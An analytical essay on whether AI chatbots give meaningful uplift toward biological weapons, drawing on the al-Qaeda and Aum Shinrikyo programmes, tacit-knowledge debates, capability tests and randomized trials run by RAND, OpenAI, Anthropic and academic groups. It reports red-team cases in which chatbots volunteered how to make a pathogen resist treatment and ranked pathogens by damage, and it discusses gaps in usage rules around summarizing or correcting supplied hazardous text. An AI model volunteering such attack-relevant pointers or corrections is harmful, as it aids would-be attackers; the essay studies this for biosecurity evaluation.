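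Of the farmer's five stages, the warnings helped al-Qaeda with "select". Its chance of completing "carry out" stayed close to zero, so its overall chance of success did too. Al-Zawahiri seems to have understood the problem, since he told Atef that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward.

The warnings may even have misled him, because these weapons were not easy for a group like his to make. But an exaggerated warning can also increase the number of people who try. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that if AI laboratory assistants make a difficult feat look achievable, more groups may attempt it, and one of them may succeed. Studies that measure uplift for a single person who has already decided to try miss this effect.

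### One speech in a thousand

Bostrom distinguishes attention hazards from data hazards, such as a weapon's blueprint, and from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the details. A warning can create an attention hazard without supplying new data or ideas, by making a known possibility more prominent. Lewis and colleagues give an older example. When Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they considered such weapons useful, then developed and used its own.

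What the adversary lacks in these cases is knowledge of which public fact matters. To put numbers on this, suppose that a politician has given 1,000 speeches, all on his website, and that one of them flatly contradicts a promise he is making now. An aide to his rival wants something to use against him but doesn't know what. If she reads the speeches in random order, the number she should expect to read, including the right one, is

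(1 + 1,000) / 2 = 500.5

At 15 minutes each, that takes about 125 hours. If somebody marks the speech for the politician, it takes 15 minutes. That person gives her only a number between 1 and 1,000, but it saves her nearly all of the 125 hours.

| What the aide has | Speeches she expects to read | Chance of finding it if she gives up after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The website | 500.5 | 10% |
| A tip that is right 60% of the time | 201 | 64% |
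| A keyword search that leaves 20 speeches | 10.5 | 100% |
| A reliable marker | 1 | 100% |

Even an unreliable tip helps a lot, because she loses only 15 minutes if it is wrong. The keyword search is almost as good as the marker, but she can use it only if she knows what to type. This weakens the usual reply that a search engine would have found the same thing, since search engines are most useful to people who already know roughly what they are looking for.

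The table's figures also depend on her recognizing the contradiction when she reads it. If she would notice it only one time in five, reading all 1,000 speeches would give her a 20% chance of finding it. A marker with a sentence of explanation would still give her a chance close to 100%.

Whether a pointer matters therefore depends on who receives it. Lewis and colleagues argue that people can openly discuss an easily discovered danger if the likely adversaries are few and highly capable, since those adversaries probably know about it or soon will. If there are many unskilled adversaries, publicizing even an easily discovered danger is risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves. Anyone can use a public chatbot, so its potential misusers probably include many more unskilled people than skilled ones.

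### An hour with chatbots at MIT

A classroom exercise at MIT gave an early indication that chatbots could do this kind of selecting. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of three or four people from a course on catastrophic risks, with no relevant technical background. They had one hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group used one computer to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other chatbots, and members could also use search engines on their own devices.

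The chatbots named four viruses, two of them in all three groups and the other two in one group each. They also directed the students to published laboratory methods and commercial services. Soice and colleagues thought the four viruses were reasonable choices and an expert would have identified the same methods.

Nobody tested any of this in a laboratory. The chatbots missed an important requirement for one virus, and Soice and colleagues conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They attributed this mostly to how little the public knows about which viruses could cause a pandemic, and warned that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". If that is right, the most dangerous thing anyone could add would be a reliable answer about which virus to choose.

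The same reasoning affected their decision to publish. They named the four viruses because they thought none was likely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released it deliberately.

Sandbrink pointed out that the exercise had no group searching for the same information with the internet alone, as later trials did. Because the students could use search engines alongside the chatbots, the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. The students had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so the course had already partly pointed them to the danger. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise without detailed records. The exercise is now mostly of historical interest, since today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

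### More recent transcripts

In 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment, then identified a security weakness that would help someone release the pathogen. Relman says in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". In another transcript from the newspaper, quoted in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries.

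These transcripts show that chatbots will rank dangers and mention them unasked. It is harder to say how much this would help anyone. Relman is an expert, so his alarm at the plan is some evidence that it was dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the plan would have worked or that a novice would have missed the weakness without the chatbot.

A better test would resemble the aide's problem. Researchers could hide one important item in a large pile of harmless documents, give people only a vague idea of what to look for, and compare those using a chatbot with those using a search engine.

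### Summarizing, ranking and volunteering

Suppose the aide pastes all 1,000 speeches into a chatbot and asks for a two-sentence summary of each. She gets 2,000 sentences and still has to spot the contradiction herself. The summaries save her a lot of reading but barely direct her attention. The availability argument is strongest here, because the chatbot keeps the speeches' own emphasis and adds little judgement.

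She might instead ask which speeches would embarrass the politician most. The chatbot would then supply the judgement she lacked. One defence is that such rankings are already public, and sometimes they are. For instance, governments publish lists of the pathogens and toxins that most concern them, and a chatbot that repeats such a list adds little for someone who knows it exists. The defence is weaker when the ranking uses criteria that no published list uses, such as what one person could manage with his own skills and budget.

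OpenAI's rule for text that users supply does not clearly separate these two requests. The rule permits both summarizing and classifying, and a chatbot could sort 1,000 supplied documents by danger without adding any text. The ban on refining dangerous details might cover some cases, but a content moderator who asks for the five most dangerous posts out of 1,000 needs the same list an attacker would want.

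Finally, the aide might ask the chatbot only to put the speeches in date order, and the chatbot might add that speech 612 contradicts the politician's current promise. This behaviour is the hardest to defend on the grounds that the speeches were already available. The aide's baseline is what she would actually have done without the chatbot. If she was never going to look for a contradiction, she would not have found this one, however easy the search would have been. Already having the text doesn't change that, because she didn't know that speech 612 mattered.

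Leaving out the unrequested remark also hurts an honest user less than refusing a request would, because she can still ask. Accidents are an important exception. Someone who mentions that she is about to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas needs an immediate warning, and she can't ask about a danger she doesn't know exists. That kind of warning mainly helps people who want to avoid harm, whereas a tip about a security weakness, given to someone who seems to be planning an attack, mainly helps the attacker.

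### Defenders need pointers too

The case for pointing at dangers is that defenders have the same search problem. The politician's own staff would want to know about speech 612 before the debate. A ministry of agriculture that can afford to prepare for only three livestock diseases needs a ranking much like the one Gemini produced. If it asks which disease to prepare for first and is told only that all of them deserve attention, it may spend its money badly.

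Take a warehouse with 50 doors and windows, one of which has a useless lock. The owner can afford five new locks. If she chooses at random, she has a 10% chance of replacing the bad one, while a burglar who tries one entrance at random has a 2% chance of picking it. His chance of getting in is therefore

0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

Now suppose that someone publishes a ranking of the locks, and that there is a 50% chance that the owner will be too slow to act on it before the burglar comes. If he has read it, his chance rises to 0.5, and the ranking has been a disaster for her. But if only one burglar in 100 reads it, the average chance is

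0.5 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.015

and the owner is slightly safer than before. So a ranking can do more good than harm even when defenders are slow, provided that few attackers use it. It also helps if the owner gets it first, and Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. One of their suggestions is to verify who is asking, which a public chatbot usually can't do.

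Their case studies show that openness can bring benefits. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice reported that a modified mouse virus killed even vaccinated animals. Critics feared someone might alter smallpox in a similar way. But some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

Secrecy can also make mistakes harder to correct. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. That limited the number of laboratories able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

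These examples are good arguments for telling defenders about dangers, but weaker arguments for having a chatbot volunteer an attack plan to a stranger, who may have no way to repair the weakness and no intention of reporting it. A chatbot could often give an honest defender most of what she needs by naming the weakness and the repair without explaining how to exploit it, though naming the weakness still shows an attacker where to look.

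Refusing can also draw attention to a danger. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. This is a particular problem when the user has supplied the text. If a chatbot translates 39 pages of a 40-page document but refuses page 17, the user knows which page to take to another translator. Refusing the whole document would avoid marking that page but would deny an honest reader the 39 harmless ones.

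## Aum Shinrikyo's failures and what correcting errors adds

Al-Zawahiri treated American warnings about biological weapons as a useful tip, but Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, eventually came to distrust them. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, after his followers had repeatedly failed to make such weapons work, Asahara concluded that the Americans were exaggerating the threat to lure groups like his into wasting their time. His followers had money, scientific training and access to published research, but they seem to have lacked anyone who could tell them what they were doing wrong.

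### A rich cult with the wrong expert

Aum grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It spent millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, second edition, 2012), a study based on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them in prison.

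The programme went wrong at every stage. Bleek, who worked on the early part of that study, thinks the cult most likely started with material that could not have made anyone ill. Production was crude and contaminated, and delivery was poor, with one member recalling a pump that "spouted like a whale". The cult may have tried to follow a technique from a published Russian paper, but Bleek thinks this was almost certainly beyond its members' abilities. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the product and stayed healthy, a sign that it might not work, but the cult still sprayed it around Tokyo. The biological attacks apparently killed no one.

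The cult's chemical weapons killed about 20 people and injured thousands when its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological results partly to the kind of skill each weapon needs. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas, he said, a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe. Aum's biological expert knew about viruses, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria.

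Secrecy made this worse. Danzig and colleagues explain that the cult's leaders did the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills (main observations reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). A chatbot could ease that trade-off, because a group afraid to approach a bacteriologist could still ask a chatbot questions. The company that runs the chatbot would have a record of them, though, unless the group used a model on its own computer.

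### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 as "we know more than we can tell".

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that this skill has been a bigger obstacle to biological weapons than access to technology. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where an institute in Russia designed weapons for other sites to produce. One plant in Kazakhstan had professional staff, state funding, samples and extensive, correct protocols, but still needed five years to produce the weapon. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the method to local conditions took three years of experiments.

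She divides tacit knowledge into several kinds. An individual builds up personal skills over years of practice and may be unaware of some of them. A team can have shared knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organization's work habits also matter.

Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* makes a similar case with a 2002 American experiment in which virologists made a synthetic poliovirus. They succeeded only after learning to judge by look and feel when one of their materials was ready. Others who lacked this skill failed to repeat the work, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

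Brent and McKelvey disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). They think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that language models can put the elements of success into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about the virus Vogel discusses and judged the guidance accurate.

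The Norwegian example is weaker than it looks. The man, Anders Breivik, also recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek points out that no evidence has emerged that he ever obtained it. His case therefore fits Danzig's view that chemistry is easier to learn from a recipe than biology. On the virus, Brent and McKelvey rely on a set of conversations, while Vogel describes people who failed in a laboratory. But those people had only a fixed protocol and could not describe what they saw to an adviser and ask whether it looked right.

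How much a model can help someone acquire tacit knowledge depends on why that knowledge is hard to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the physics of riding a bicycle can be fully explained, but that nobody can compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this kind of explanation and holds that some skill can't be written down at all. A model could help a great deal if the only problem is that there is too much to write, because it can supply the relevant detail when a person needs it, but more conversation won't help if the knowledge can't be put into words.

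At least some tacit knowledge can be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can study experts' decisions, infer the unstated knowledge behind them, and turn it into steps for novices. This works where a record of decisions exists, but a technician's hand movements usually leave none. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can verbalize some tacit knowledge, but objects to analysts who define all of it that way. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the knowledge needed for any particular task can be verbalized.

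### A bread recipe that fails 95 times in 100

The dispute over tacit knowledge is about what a correct text leaves out. Many public texts also contain mistakes, which affect the availability argument more directly.

Suppose a popular bread recipe gives one wrong quantity and hundreds of websites have copied it. People who follow it get a good loaf 5% of the time. With the right quantity, they get one 80% of the time, an uplift of 75 percentage points. Of every 16 people who succeed with the corrected recipe, 15 would have failed with the original.

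Now suppose the recipe is in German and the baker reads only English. A perfect translation raises her chance of success from zero to only 5%, because it reproduces the wrong quantity. Correcting the quantity then raises it to 80%. She needs both, but a free program can supply the translation, while the correction has to come from someone who knows the right quantity. A baker who reads German wouldn't need the translation but would need the correction just as much.

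So the availability argument can be true of the recipe and still say very little about the help. What anyone can find is a method that nearly always fails. The argument's third premise, that a transformation puts nothing new into the world, is false if the correct quantity appears nowhere in public. If it does appear somewhere, the baker still has to recognize it. Say that one website in 20 has the right number. If she picks a site at random, her chance of a good loaf is

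0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0875

or about 9%. Comparing the sites may make things worse, since 19 of them agree and she will probably take the odd one out for a misprint.

This has two limits. A professional baker may see at once that the quantity is absurd, in which case the correction adds almost nothing for her. Anyone can also learn from failure, which the next table doesn't account for. It gives the chance of at least one good loaf if each attempt has an independent 5% or 80% chance of success.

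| Loaves the baker can afford to try | Original recipe | Corrected recipe | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 75 |
| 10 | 40% | Almost 100% | 60 |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% | 8 |

The table is rough, because a baker who keeps making the same mistake may fail all 50 times, while one who experiments may find the error by the fifth. But a correction is clearly worth most to people who can't try often. Bread is cheap, and the baker knows within hours whether it worked. A group making weapons spends more money on each attempt and risks injury and arrest. Danzig and colleagues wrote that "trial and error entail risk", in a passage quoted by Fox News, and Aum dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 when it expected a police raid. Someone who could have told its members which mistake they were making would have reduced the number of attempts they needed, and therefore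 their exposure.

However, Aum had more than one mistake to fix. If the bread recipe has three wrong quantities, and each divides the chance of success by 16, the baker succeeds about twice in 10,000 attempts. Correcting one error raises her chance to 0.3%, correcting a second raises it to 5%, and correcting the last raises it to 80%. The first correction looks harmless beside the third, which seems decisive, although they may be equally difficult and the baker could have asked for them in any order. A model given only one of her questions can't determine whether its answer is the first correction or the last.

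Bleek's account of Aum's many other problems suggests that correcting one detail would almost certainly not have given the cult a working biological weapon. But a patient adviser who worked through the problems one by one might have helped far more than all the scientific papers the cult could find.

### What tests of troubleshooting measure

Researchers have tried to measure whether models could be that adviser. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions. The report ranks the Beam model among the highest-performing models on the virology knowledge that the test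 measures.

The experts scored so low that beating them doesn't show a model is reliable. A model that scored 42% would double their score and still be wrong more often than right. That could help someone who can easily try several suggestions, but it could ruin the work of someone who has only one chance.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, reports a more direct test of tacit knowledge. OpenAI used unpublished multiple-choice questions that it had written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Some could be answered only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors, and others only by people who had tried the procedure. All the models beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

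The results of the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge support Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can express much of what people used to learn only from colleagues or from practice. But every answer on such a test has to fit into words, so the results don't measure skills that nobody could turn into a question.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger advantage for models. It wrote open-ended questions about common problems in experimental work, and experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and every leading model AISI now tests does so. The best models score almost 90% higher than the experts, or roughly 83% where the experts get 44%. Other models marked the answers, and AISI is still working on how to check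 their marking.

AISI also asked models about photographs of the kind a beginner might take when something looks wrong. Until recently the models' advice was far worse than a PhD student's, but in mid-2025 models beat the experts for the first time. This bears on Vogel's example of judging by eye whether a material is ready, because a photograph might partly show that. It doesn't show how the material feels, though, and the person still has to know when to take the photograph.

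### From a right answer to a good loaf

A test question describes the problem for the model. In a kitchen or a laboratory, the person has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the advice. Suppose a novice baker notices a problem in time with a probability of 0.5, describes it well enough with a probability of 0.6, and carries out good advice correctly with a probability of 0.5. An adviser who is right 44% of the time then solves her problem with a probability of

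0.5 × 0.6 × 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.066

An adviser who is right 83% of the time solves it with a probability of about 0.125. The better adviser nearly doubles her chance but adds only six percentage points. A good model could also raise the 0.6 by asking about things she hasn't mentioned, such as how cold her kitchen is. Tests that supply the whole problem in advance don't measure that kind of help, so they can understate a model's value as well as overstate it.

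In AISI's internal studies in real laboratories, novices could succeed at difficult tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But a determined person will probably both ask more questions and work more carefully, so the link between use and success doesn't show that asking more questions caused the success. Randomly assigning novices to work with or without a model is a better way to find out whether it helps.

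### Commas, cups and smoking ovens

OpenAI lets its models improve the grammar of dangerous text that a user supplies, but not correct or clarify instructions meant for harm. Fixing the grammar often clarifies the instructions too. For example, a recipe might read "heat the milk add the yeast when cool stir". An editor could change this to "Heat the milk. Add the yeast. When cool, stir." or to "Heat the milk. Add the yeast when cool. Stir." The first version may kill the yeast because the milk is still hot. Both versions are grammatical, so choosing the right one takes knowledge of baking, whereas correcting the spelling of "yeast" would not.

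Converting units is usually just arithmetic. Any calculator can turn 500 grams into 17.6 ounces, but it won't fix an error in the original figure. Sometimes the original unit is unclear. An Australian tablespoon holds 20 millilitres and an American one about 15, so a model converting a recipe that says only "three tablespoons" has to work out which country the recipe came from. Similarly, an oven temperature of 200 could be Celsius or Fahrenheit. When the model has to infer the original unit, it is correcting an omission, which is harder than doing the conversion.

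Noticing an inconsistency is harder to classify. Suppose the list of ingredients gives the right amount of salt and the instructions give the wrong one. The model points out that the two numbers differ but doesn't say which is right. The baker can now try one and, if the loaf fails, try the other. Her chance of at least one good loaf in two attempts is

1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81

which is about what the full correction would have given her in one. If there are only two candidates, then, pointing out the conflict is worth nearly as much as resolving it. Where the text gives a single number and the model says only that it looks wrong, the baker has much more searching to do. A model that wants to avoid either kind of help can translate both numbers exactly as they stand, though an honest user would be poorly served by a translator who noticed the conflict and kept quiet.

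Safety warnings are the most uncomfortable case. If a recipe would fill the kitchen with smoke, nearly everyone would want the model to mention it, but in a dangerous project the same warning could keep someone alive to finish it. Danzig and colleagues found that repeated accidents in Aum's programmes did not deter the cult, and a warning alone probably would not have either. But an accident could also hurt neighbours, who don't deserve it, and the person attempting the project may be a foolish teenager. A reasonable compromise is to say that the step could injure people and that the person should stop, without explaining how to do it safely, because that explanation would be a correction like any other.

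### When the model makes the mistake

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to optimistic accounts of AI help by arguing that models make critical errors in protocols and troubleshooting advice that a non-expert can't spot. This is true, but a non-expert can't spot the errors in the public text either, so the test is whether the model removes more errors than it adds.

How much a model's corrections help depends on how reliable the text was to begin with. Suppose good bread recipes work 80% of the time and faulty ones 5%, and a model repairs 90% of the faulty recipes it sees but spoils 5% of the good ones. If 30% of public recipes are faulty, a baker who picks one at random succeeds 57.5% of the time without the model and about 75% of the time with it. If only 2% are faulty, the model lowers her chance from 78.5% to about 76%. With these figures, the model helps on balance when more than about one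 recipe in 20 is faulty. The reply is therefore strongest for texts that were already reliable. It gives little reassurance about unreliable texts, even though their unreliability is often the reason for thinking that publishing them did no harm.

To measure the net effect, researchers could plant known errors in some of a set of harmless laboratory procedures, then randomly assign beginners to work from the text alone, with a search engine, with a free model, or with a leading model. Judges who didn't know what help each person had received would decide whether the experiment worked. The researchers would also need to record every error that a model introduced into a correct procedure, and to count attempts, since a beginner who succeeds on the eighth try has a very different baseline from one who succeeds on the first. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists who already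 use AI in their experiments. That would help show how experts cope with bad advice, but experts are the people most likely to notice planted errors on their own.

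## Trials that compare AI help with the internet alone

Troubleshooting questions test a model by itself, so to find out what people can do with one, researchers can run a randomized controlled trial. They give two groups the same task and the same internet access, randomly choose which group also gets AI, and count how many people in each group succeed. This is the most direct test of the availability argument. Both groups can use everything public, so if the argument is right, they should do about equally well. If the group with AI does much better, AI must have given people something they were failing to get from public sources.

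### Two trials from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is a RAND study in which small groups played attackers planning a biological attack. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a language model. There were 15 groups of three, according to Walsh (2024), and judges scored how workable each plan was. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that plans written with a model's help scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

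OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial. It involved 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions covering the process from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

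On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain them. The people with GPT-4 didn't finish faster or find the questions easier. The biologists' larger gains could be due to the version of GPT-4 they used, because OpenAI gave only them a version that never refused.

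OpenAI saw from the search histories that people found step-by-step protocols, even for quite dangerous agents, more easily than it had expected. This supports the availability argument, at least for people who have studied some biology. OpenAI also suspected that part of the gain in completeness arose because a model puts every detail into its answer, whereas a person using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

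### Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported the ratio between them as 2.53. A third group, which had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%.

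Anthropic's analysis treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable. Opus 4 fell below that, but so narrowly that the company released it with the stricter protections mentioned earlier. That caution was sensible because the groups were small. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

According to the same analysis, a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. But the internet group scored 25%, so no model, however dangerous, could have reached either threshold in this trial. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points.

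All the participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors, so perhaps none of their plans would have worked as written. A plan with nine of its ten steps right may score 90% and still fail, so a ratio of 2.53 between scores doesn't mean that anyone was 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The novices had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants.

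Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials. The novices received goals without instructions, had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

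The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
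| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The intervals show which true ratios fit the data reasonably well. For the core tasks, AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

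There are still signs that AI helped a little. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and grew its cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of many comparisons, and regular attendees may differ between the groups. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

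AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Quick but incorrect advice seems to have cancelled much of the benefit. During the study, the AI group came to think less of the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

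More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded in growing cells without a teacher or AI, even though the task depends on tacit knowledge. This is some of the best evidence for the availability argument, although few of these novices managed the harder tasks.

Forecasters had expected AI to help more. Experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they also thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

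### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result the same month. In the study, 57 novices worked on questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The paper describes the AI group as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

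On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. Novices with AI therefore outscored experts who didn't have it, at least on a written test.

One task came close to testing the possession version of the availability argument, in which the requester already has the text. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology problem. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, not a significant difference. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding the paper, so supplying it removed most of the advantage. This fits the possession argument well, but only about 15 people did the task, and the instructions accidentally left out a required part. Participants could also read the paper, so the result doesn't show how much a translation would help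 someone who can't.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated that AI increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points. This would matter a great deal if it were reliable, but the interval runs from 6 to 67 points, and only 17% of participants with AI gave even one answer labelled as a major correction in the analysis.

### Why the answers differ

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares these studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. One reason is that a model can do nearly all of a computer task itself, so the person only has to copy the answer. In a laboratory, the person also has to notice what is going wrong and fix it by hand. Written plans fall in between, because a grader gives credit for each good part and nobody has to carry the plan out.

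Time limits also matter. OpenAI's participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices in the laboratory had 156 hours and unlimited attempts. People who can keep trying will find some of their mistakes without help. A short trial may therefore overstate what AI adds for a patient attacker, and a long one may understate what it adds for someone in a hurry.

The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Suppose AI raises the chance of writing a workable plan from 24% to 60%, and one person in ten with a workable plan can carry it out. The chance of success then rises from 2.4% to 6%. The ratio is 2.5 in both cases, but in a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group, we would expect about two successes without AI and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 lies just inside the interval that Hong and colleagues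 found for the core tasks, though the two ratios measure different things.

### What a trial of 150 people can miss

Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its power. Suppose that AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, and that each group has 75 people. Luck will move the observed gap up or down, typically by

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 75) = 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. To pass the usual test of whether AI helps, the observed gap must be at least 1.645 times as large as this, or about seven points. The true gap is only five, so the trial will find a significant result a little less than a third of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, it would need about 340 people in each group.

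Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculated afterwards that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

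Rare gains are even easier to miss. Suppose that AI lets one novice in 100 do something that none could do before. The chance that nobody in a group of 77 succeeds is

0.99^77 = 0.46

so nearly half of such trials would see no successes at all, and a single success would look like a fluke. If the task were making a weapon that could kill thousands, that one person would matter far more than a 14-point gain in growing cells.

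### Other limits of these trials

Some participants used AI poorly. On several of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph, an obvious step when cells look strange. A determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. However, the novices who used AI most were not significantly better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots may not be enough.

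The models are also old by now. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, notes that companies released four leading models during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about every six months to check the faster question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models soon master most of those tests. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, and it is even less suitable for that at the end of 2026.

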